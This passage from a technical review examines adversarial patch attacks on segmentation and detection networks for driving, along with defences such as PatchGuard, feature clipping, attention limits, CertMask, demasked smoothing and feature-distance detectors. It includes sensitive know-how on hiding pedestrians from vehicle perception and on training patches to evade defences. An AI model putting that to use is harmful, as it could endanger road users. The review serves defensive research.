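The 2026 decal study is the most carefully controlled recent test of printing, but its attack is not remote because the decals lie on the vehicles they are meant to hide. Most of the effect also occurred under the decal. In simulated images, SegFormer-B0 lost 11.1% of the vehicle's visible pixels under the decal and 1.9% elsewhere on the vehicle.

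For the physical test, the researchers put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each scene with and without the decal. They chose camera distances that made the models look the same size as real vehicles seen from the air. In the 21 photo pairs that matched the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle every time, even with the decal.

With no successes in n independent trials, the highest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

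$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 21, the upper limit is 13.3%. The simulated success rate of 12.1% is below that limit, so the test cannot show that printing weakened the attack. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera poses, and counting each pose as one trial raises the upper limit to about 35%.

Another failed attack in the study also reflected weak optimisation. A printable decal trained against a Swin segmentation network at first succeeded only 0.5% of the time, about the same as an unoptimised design. After the researchers fixed a problem in the optimisation, it succeeded 5.9% of the time.

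Other printed tests have also succeeded with patches attached to their targets. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a printed patch on a real cylinder made a segmentation network label the cylinder as a cube. This result does not show that the patch would have affected a second object beside the cylinder.

### Attacking an unknown network

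An attacker may not know which network a vehicle uses. Shekhar and colleagues' 2025 patches had almost no effect on networks they were not trained on. Nesti and colleagues, whose patches were twice as large, found somewhat more transfer between networks. On Cityscapes, a patch trained on one network lowered another's mIoU by 2 to 9 points more than a random patch did, but this transfer nearly disappeared on the simulated billboards.

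These results suggest that a patch is unlikely to work by chance on an unfamiliar network, but neither study trained its patches to transfer. *OmniPatch* did, with some success. An attacker might also obtain a copy of a widely used network and so not need transfer.

Shekhar and colleagues describe their patches as more realistic for driving because they trained them on rescaled, cropped and flipped images. However, they pasted in the patch after making these changes, so it always appeared at the same size, straight on and at the centre of the image. Their results show that a patch can work on unfamiliar street scenes, but not that it would work from different distances or angles.

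The type of error matters as well as the number of wrong pixels. While the patches were being trained on PIDNet-S and PIDNet-M, they had almost no effect on sky and little on vegetation. In one example, a patch made PIDNet-L label part of the road ahead as sidewalk. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that such an error could make a car brake or swerve, but they did not connect the network to a driving system.

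### From a wrong label to a driving decision

A driving system usually combines a network's detections across several frames, compares them with data from other sensors and then plans a path. Each stage may correct an error or pass it on.

A tracker links detections of the same object across frames and predicts where the object will be next. It can keep an object briefly after the detector misses it, so an error in one frame may have no effect. Suppose a tracker drops a pedestrian after ten missed frames in a row, and a patch hides the pedestrian in half of all frames. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing any particular ten frames in a row would be about 0.1%. But a patch stays in the scene and the view changes gradually, so errors are likely to come in runs. One patch with a 50% success rate could therefore cause only brief flickers, while another with the same rate hides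 the pedestrian for several seconds.

The length of such a run matters because the car keeps moving. At 50 kilometres per hour, it travels about 14 metres in one second, which is ten frames for a camera recording ten per second. It then needs roughly another 14 metres to stop under hard braking. If a patch works only at close range, as the outdoor poster mostly did, the system may already have detected the pedestrian and begun to slow down. But if someone steps into view late, the system would have no earlier track of them to act on.

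Many trackers add a new object only after several matching detections. A false object could therefore become a track if it is detected in a consistent position, but may never do so if its detections are scattered across frames and places.

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves, can provide evidence that a printed pattern does not directly alter. Both may still register a pedestrian whom the camera network misses. Whether the car brakes depends on how the system combines the evidence. A planner that avoids any solid obstacle could respond without identifying it, while one that requires the camera to confirm each object might not. Lidar can also provide evidence against a false obstacle that appears only in the camera network's output.

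Combining sensors does not guarantee independent checks, because some networks merge camera and lidar features before they detect objects. A patch's signal could then affect the joint result, as it did in Alam and colleagues' multi-camera detector.

How much the remaining errors affect driving depends on the planner, and a drop in mIoU does not measure this. Labeling distant sky as building may not change the car's path at all, but labeling the lane ahead as sidewalk might make the car brake or steer away, even if only a few pixels are wrong. Missing a pedestrian in the car's path is more urgent than missing one beyond the next junction.

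A closed-loop test includes these effects because the system's decisions move the vehicle, which changes what the camera sees next. In 2022, Cao, Guo and colleagues attacked a simulated lane-centring system, which came close to the relevant case. The patches in *TAPDreamer* made a robot fail its tasks.

The main tests of remote patches in this section measured only the network's output. Lee and Kolter recorded missing bounding boxes, and Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues recorded wrong labels while a person drove the car. To show that a patch can make a vehicle fail, researchers would have to run the complete driving system with the patch and with a plain control in the same place, then compare collisions, unnecessary braking and departures from the lane.

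## Defences that limit or detect remote influence

A defence can restrict how far a patch's signal spreads, remove the patch before the network processes the image, or look for predictions that the patch has changed. Most published defences protect image classifiers, so their results are weak evidence of whether a patch could still hide a separate object in a street scene.

A defence also has to withstand an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and trains the patch against the defended network. Many defences fail to do so. Local gradient smoothing, for example, dims areas of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. *STRAP-ViT* lists its accuracy against a patch as 70.6%, but when Yu and colleagues trained patches through the smoothing step, a ResNet-50 with this defence classified only about 1% of images correctly. The tests used different networks, but that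 is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Small receptive fields

PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields to limit how many features a patch can corrupt. Suppose the patch is p pixels wide, each final feature has a receptive field r pixels wide, and neighbouring features are s image pixels apart. In each direction, the patch overlaps the fields of at most

$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

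features. For a 32-pixel patch on BagNet-17, whose features have 17-pixel fields and are 8 pixels apart, w is 6. On ResNet-50, the fields are so wide that the same patch can corrupt every feature.

If a classifier averages its features, even a few corrupted ones can decide the result, because a single feature can be extremely large. For each class, PatchGuard therefore discards the w×w window of features that supports the class most strongly, then adds up the remaining evidence. If the corrupted features form that window, they have no effect. Otherwise, they contribute no more evidence than the discarded window would have. The attacker can also erase evidence for the correct class, but only within the corrupted features. PatchGuard can therefore certify a prediction by checking that the correct class would still win in the worst case at every patch position. Knowing the defence doesn't help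 an attacker change a certified prediction.

The small receptive fields make the classifier much less accurate. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists PatchGuard's clean accuracy on ImageNet as 55.1% with a BagNet, compared with 82.3% for an undefended ResNet. PatchGuard's certified accuracy, the share of images it is guaranteed to classify correctly despite a patch, was 32.3% for patches covering 1% of the image and 19.7% for those covering 3%.

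Yu and colleagues also applied PatchGuard's discarding step to an ordinary ResNet-50. Clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 67.0%, but accuracy under adaptive attack rose from 0.3% to between 31.6% and 33.8%. These test results don't guarantee robustness, because a patch can corrupt features outside the discarded window when the receptive fields are large.

In a segmentation network, small receptive fields would limit how many labels a patch could change. They would also remove context that these networks use to recognise objects, and a detector lost about 17 points of clean mAP when Saha and colleagues narrowed its receptive field.

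### Clipping large features

The feature-norm clipping of Yu and colleagues keeps the large receptive field but limits the length of each feature vector. If $f_{ij}$ is the vector at position (i, j), the clipped vector is

$$g_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}}{\lVert f_{ij}\rVert}\,\min\!\big(\lVert f_{ij}\rVert,\ \alpha\,\overline{\lVert f\rVert}\big)$$

where $\overline{\lVert f\rVert}$ is the average length over the whole map and α is a constant, usually between 1.0 and 1.2. Vectors longer than α times the average are shortened to that length and keep their direction.

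Suppose a map has 1,000 positions. The patch covers 20 of them and produces vectors of length 10, while all the others have length 1. The average length is 1.18, so with α = 1.1 the limit is 1.30, and the patch's vectors shrink from 10 to 1.30. The attacker can raise the limit by making the patch's vectors longer, but even a length of 100 would raise it only to 3.28. Clipping after every block of the network also makes it hard for such long vectors to build up.

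The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with α = 1.1. The patches came from the LaVAN attack and were trained separately against each network, defended or undefended.

| Network | Clean, undefended | Clean, clipped | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.5% |
| Inception-V3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.3% | 59.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.8% | 48.9% |

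These gains are large for a defence that adds about 5% to ResNet-50's computation and needs no new weights. In the same setting with α = 1.0, fitting the patch to a single image lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 50.6%, so the defence also helped against image-specific patches.

Clipping should work better against flooding than against imitation, because a patch that imitates ordinary context can mislead the network through the direction of vectors whose length is normal. Yu and colleagues tested only classifiers, so its effect on remote patches in segmentation or detection remains a prediction.

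### Limiting attention weights

Attention needs a different limit, because a patch can capture most of the weight at distant positions. The smoothed attention of Gu and colleagues divides every attention score by a temperature τ greater than 1 before softmax:

$$m_{ij}=\frac{e^{a_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{a_{il}/\tau}}$$

Attention can be smoothed by dividing the scores by a temperature τ before the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly but sets no maximum. With τ = 2, an attacker who can double the differences between scores restores the original weights. Gu and colleagues found that smoothing made DeiT classifiers more robust with little loss of clean accuracy, but it barely helped Swin, whose attention already operates within local windows.

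The Robust Attention Mechanism of Yuan and colleagues sets a strict maximum T on each weight. Before softmax, it replaces each score a with

$$a'=\frac12\left(\frac{a}{1+|a|}+1\right)B,\qquad B=\ln\!\left((N-1)\frac{T}{1-T}\right)$$

where N is the number of tokens. The fraction a/(1 + |a|) always lies between −1 and 1, so a′ lies between 0 and B. A token's weight is highest when its own new score is B and the other N − 1 scores are 0. Even then,

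$$m\le\frac{e^B}{e^B+(N-1)}=\frac{(N-1)\frac{T}{1-T}}{(N-1)\frac{T}{1-T}+(N-1)}=T$$

Yuan and colleagues used T = 0.3. With 1,024 tokens, this gives B = ln(1,023 × 0.3/0.7) = ln 438.4 ≈ 6.08, so the highest possible weight is 438.4/(438.4 + 1,023) = 0.3.

The weight usually stays far below that maximum. The table shows how much weight one patch token receives when the other 1,023 tokens all have the same score.

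| Patch token's score | Other tokens' scores | Ordinary attention | Smoothed, τ = 2 | Robust Attention Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 96% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0 | over 99.9% | 96% | 1.7% |
| 10 | −10 | over 99.9% | 96% | 20% |

If the other scores stay at 0, the patch token cannot exceed 2%, however high its own score. To approach 30%, the attacker also has to make the other scores strongly negative.

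However, the maximum applies to each token separately, and a patch can cover many tokens. A 150-pixel patch in the corner of a 512-pixel image completely covers 81 tiles of 16×16 pixels. If the other tokens' scores are 0, those 81 tokens could together take up to 64% of the weight, and in the worst case the formula allows 97%. The proof therefore gives little protection against a patch of the size that Yuan and colleagues tested.

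The mechanism also sets a random half of the attention weights to zero, both in training and in use. This can remove a patch that fills one token, but the chance of removing all 81 tokens at once is negligible. In tests on SegFormer, random dropping alone reduced the attacker's score only from 49.32% to 46.77%, while the limit alone reduced it to 34.11% and the two together to 33.72%.

### How much the attention limit helps

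Yuan and colleagues tested both attention defences on segmentation models, using the same corner patch and Permute task they had used to compare undefended models. A higher attack score means that the model assigned the attacker's chosen labels to more of the image.

| Model | Clean mIoU, undefended | Clean, smoothed | Clean, robust | Attack score, undefended | Attack, smoothed | Attack, robust |
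|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, ResNet-50 | 42.06% | 41.94% | 42.04% | 40.42% | 32.02% | 14.59% |
| Segmenter, ViT | 49.66% | 44.83% | 49.11% | 70.41% | 57.01% | 53.76% |
| UPerNet, DeiT | 45.37% | 44.14% | 44.65% | 79.16% | 75.09% | 51.70% |
| SeMask, Swin | 49.35% | 45.86% | 48.64% | 30.60% | 22.48% | 18.30% |
| UPerNet, Swin | 47.56% | 47.38% | 46.81% | 22.75% | 18.04% | 14.31% |

The Robust Attention Mechanism weakened the attack on every model and lowered clean mIoU by less than one point. Smoothing usually helped less, and it lowered Segmenter's clean mIoU by almost five points. For some models, though, architecture mattered more than either defence. Even with the Robust Attention Mechanism, Segmenter and the DeiT model were more vulnerable than either Swin model without a defence.

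The defence lowered the attack score, but the networks still mislabelled most pixels outside the patch. Under the Permute attack, the defended SegFormer labelled only 13.94% of these pixels correctly, compared with 7.57% without the defence and 82.22% on clean images. The defended non-local network labelled 25.57% correctly. Much of the improvement in attack score therefore came from replacing the attacker's chosen label with a different wrong one, so the defence has limited value against an attacker who only wants a pedestrian to go undetected.

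Yuan and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks, one that rewards variation in the attention weights and one that rewards attention to the patch. Against the defended DeiT model, these attacks scored 37.12% and 39.10% on Permute, well below the standard attack's 51.70%. An attack that uses knowledge of the defence should do at least as well as one that doesn't, so these were poor tests of the worst case. AutoAttack, a general-purpose combination of four methods, scored 60.37%.

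The formula for the new scores may also make the defence look stronger than it is. The slope of a/(1 + |a|) is 1/(1 + |a|)², which falls from 1 at a score of 0 to 1/121 at a score of 10. Gradient-based attacks therefore get very little signal when scores are large, and the gradient through softmax is already weak. Yuan and colleagues partly addressed this by including Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, which optimises the scores before softmax. That attack scored 34.12% on the defended SegFormer, about the same as the standard attack, while AutoAttack scored 39.14%.

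Adversarial training, a common general defence that trains the model on attacked images, gave similar protection to the Robust Attention Mechanism but took about three times as long. On Cityscapes, an untargeted patch reduced SegFormer's mIoU to 23.62% without a defence, 32.67% with the Robust Attention Mechanism and 32.88% with adversarial training. With both defences, mIoU was only slightly higher, at 33.52%.

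### Masking the patch

Covering the patch before the network processed the image would make the size of the receptive field irrelevant, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is. CertMask therefore makes many copies of the image, each with a blank rectangle in a different position, and classifies every copy.

A 39-pixel square patch covers about 3% of a 224×224 image. A 56-pixel square mask hides the whole patch as long as the patch's centre lies within the mask's central square, which is 56 − 39 = 17 pixels wide. Covering 224 pixels takes ⌈224/17⌉ = 14 mask positions in each direction, or 196 masked copies of the image in total. At least one copy hides the patch completely, wherever the attacker put it.

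The main version of CertMask places masks closer together so that they cover every position six times. For this patch and mask, the formula of Lyu and colleagues gives 40 × 27 = 1,080 masked copies of each image. The defence doesn't need a special network, but running a network 1,080 times per image would be a heavy computing load for a moving car.

On ImageNet, a vision transformer had a clean accuracy of 84.5% with CertMask and 84.8% without a defence. CertMask's reported certified accuracy was 74.0% for patches covering 3% of the image. PatchCleanser, an earlier masking defence, had a clean accuracy of 83.8% and a certified accuracy of 59.0%.

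CertMask's theorems prove only that enough masks cover the patch, not that the vote returns the correct class. If the masked copies disagree and one class appears exactly k times, where k is the number of masks that cover each position, CertMask returns that class, because the k copies without the patch should agree on the correct answer. But if a patch made the network answer "cat" in exactly six of the 1,080 copies and the correct "dog" in the other 1,074, CertMask with k = 6 would return "cat".

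PatchCleanser avoids the problem by taking any masked copy whose prediction differs from the majority and masking it again in every position, which is slower. Its proof covers the complete voting procedure, for images that the network classifies correctly under every pair of masks. CertMask's higher certified figures therefore rest on a weaker argument. Both defences apply only to image classification.

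### Altering suspicious tokens

*STRAP-ViT* tries to find the patch and alter only the tokens that it affects. It converts each token's features into a probability distribution p and compares this with a reference distribution q from clean images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

Here H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. The divergence is 0 when p and q are identical and reaches ln 2, or about 0.69, when they don't overlap. The defence selects the two to eight tokens with the highest divergence and applies a random combination of three transformations, which limit, shrink or rescale the tokens' features. It does this before the first attention layer, so an altered token cannot spread its original signal to the rest of the image.

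The defence raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from 3.6% to 78.8% against a 40-pixel patch and lowered clean accuracy only from 80.5% to 80.1%. In the adaptive test, the attacker trained the patch through the transformations and kept its divergence within the range of clean tokens. Accuracy then fell by up to 15% from the clean baseline, much more than in the standard test.

The paper's other results are less reliable. One accuracy figure is 100.3%, which is impossible. The results for attacks with two, three and four patches, both with and without the defence, are identical to those for a different attack that used a single patch at three sizes. The evidence that STRAP-ViT works against several patches is therefore weak. STRAP-ViT also has no certificate and was tested only on classifiers.

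### Certified segmentation

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced demasked smoothing, which provides a guarantee for individual pixels. The method hides parts of the image, reconstructs them with a separate network, and segments the results. It works with any segmentation network without retraining it.

One version aims to recover the correct labels. It cuts the image into vertical strips at least as wide as the largest patch it must withstand, then makes five copies, each showing only every fifth strip. The patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips, so it appears in at most two copies. The defence then assigns each pixel the label predicted from most copies.

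Suppose the network labels a pixel "person" in all five copies of a clean image. An attacker's patch leaves at least three copies unchanged, so "person" keeps its majority and the final label cannot change. This guarantee holds however far the patch is from the pixel and however large the network's receptive field is, because those three copies contain no part of the patch. If only four of the five copies had produced the label "person" at first, the patch might change two of those four labels, and there would be no guarantee.

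This defence removes context and detail. Each copy contains only a fifth of the original image, so the network has to label most pixels from reconstructed content. A pedestrian narrower than a strip may be completely hidden in four of the five copies.

Another version detects attacks but doesn't correct them. Its masks hide less of the image and are arranged so that at least one masked copy always hides the whole patch. The defence compares every copy's label for a pixel with the network's normal output and raises an alarm if any of them disagree. If a patch changes the normal label, the copy that hides the patch still gives the old one, so the defence always raises an alarm. This version keeps the network's normal labels, but it can raise alarms on clean images where the copies disagree.

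On ADE20K, demasked smoothing certified an average of 48% of pixels for recovery against patches covering 0.5% of the image, and 64% for detection against patches covering 1%. Its guarantees therefore cover remote effects, but not for every pixel outside the patch. The percentage of certified pixels is also a poor measure of protection for small objects, because most of those pixels could be sky or road while a pedestrian remains unprotected.

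The certificate applies to one patch up to a stated size. Two separate patches could appear in four of the five copies, and those four could outvote the fifth. Protecting against both patches in the same way would take nine copies, each showing only a ninth of the image. Lyu and colleagues state that CertMask's guarantee extends to several patches, but only if they are close enough for one mask to cover them all.

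The size limit matters on a road because a patch grows in the image as a car approaches. The 2-by-1-metre poster in the earlier camera example covers 0.5% of the image at about 14 metres, so a recovery certificate for 0.5% patches no longer applies at shorter distances, where the car has the least time to react. A wide poster could exceed the strip width even farther away than that.

Certified and tested accuracy are not directly comparable. In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues list pixel accuracy under attack as 41.96% for a non-local network with a certified defence, 87.96% for the Robust Attention Mechanism and 85.12% for no defence. If the first figure is a guaranteed minimum, as its low value suggests, the certified defence may do much better against the attack tested. The other two figures could fall under a stronger attack.

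### Finding the affected pixels

Finding the patch is a different task from finding the object it affects. The patch changes the pixels it covers, so a detector can look for unusual textures or features there. If the patch hides a pedestrian elsewhere in the image from the network, the pedestrian's pixels stay the same, and only the network's internal features and output change. A defence that finds the patch can cover it and run the network again, while one that finds only the pedestrian's pixels can still flag their labels as unreliable.

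Nakka and Salzmann built a detector for the affected pixels. For each layer ℓ, they used training images to calculate the average feature vector $\mu_c^\ell$ for each class c and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$, which describes how features normally vary. The confidence score for a feature vector $x_j^\ell$ at position j is

$$C(x_j^\ell)=\max_c\ -\big(x_j^\ell-\mu_c^\ell\big)^{\top}\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\big(x_j^\ell-\mu_c^\ell\big)$$

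This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. The distance gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. For example, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance if the feature's variance is 4, but 16 if the variance is 0.25.

The detector takes score maps from five to seven layers, scales them to the same size, and combines them with logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns how much weight to give each layer. It can then estimate whether each pixel's label has changed. A separate classifier uses the sum of the scores in each layer to warn about the whole image.

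Nakka and Salzmann compared this detector with two earlier methods that look for inconsistencies. The first, which Xiao and others proposed in 2018, cuts 50 pairs of overlapping 256×256 crops from the image and checks whether the network gives the same labels where the crops overlap. Each crop shows the shared pixels in a different context, so a remote patch might change their labels in only one crop. The second method uses a network to redraw the scene from the predicted labels and compares the drawing with the original image. If the labels omit a pedestrian, the drawing should show road where the image shows a person.

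The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The universal patch was meant to change labels everywhere. The selected-block attack altered only the most sensitive parts of the background to hide people and vehicles.

| Network and attack | Overlapping crops, image | Redrawn scene, image | Feature distance, image | Feature distance, pixel |
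|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, universal patch | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| PSPNet, universal patch | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| PSANet, universal patch | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DANet, universal patch | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| FCN, selected blocks | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| PSPNet, selected blocks | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PSANet, selected blocks | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
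| DANet, selected blocks | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The crop method scored at least 0.89 against noise that covered the whole image but was close to chance against selected blocks. It averages agreement over many crops, so a few wrong labels on one car barely affect the result. The detection version of demasked smoothing also compares labels under different contexts, but it does so for every pixel. Its masks guarantee that at least one masked copy of the image excludes the patch.

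A defence could also check whether the predicted objects are likely to appear together. This might catch Saha and colleagues' patch, which made a network label a car as a dining table, because dining tables are rarely found in the street. It would probably miss a pedestrian relabelled as road, since an empty road is plausible. It could also raise false alarms about real objects in unusual places, which a driving system particularly needs to recognise.

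The pixel scores for selected blocks are the most relevant to remote attacks, because the detector had to find changed labels on objects that the attacker had not altered. A detector with scores of 0.82 to 0.94 is useful but would still raise many false alarms. Suppose an attack changes 1.7% of the labels in a 1,024×512 image, about 8,900 pixels, and the detector finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88. It would flag about 7,100 pixels correctly and about 103,000 wrongly. Grouping pixels into objects might remove many of these errors, but Nakka and Salzmann acknowledged that their detector's localisation needed improvement.

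The detector leaves the network's labels unchanged, so it does not lower clean accuracy, but it adds computation and can raise false alarms. Nakka and Salzmann trained and tested it on separate portions of their attack data, and did not report an attack designed to evade it. An attacker could add the Mahalanobis distance to the patch's loss and search for a pattern that changes the label but keeps the features close to a class average. Saha and colleagues' patch classifier failed almost completely once they trained patches to evade it. Hiding changes across several layers may be harder than fooling a single classifier, but the high scores in the table do not show how much harder.
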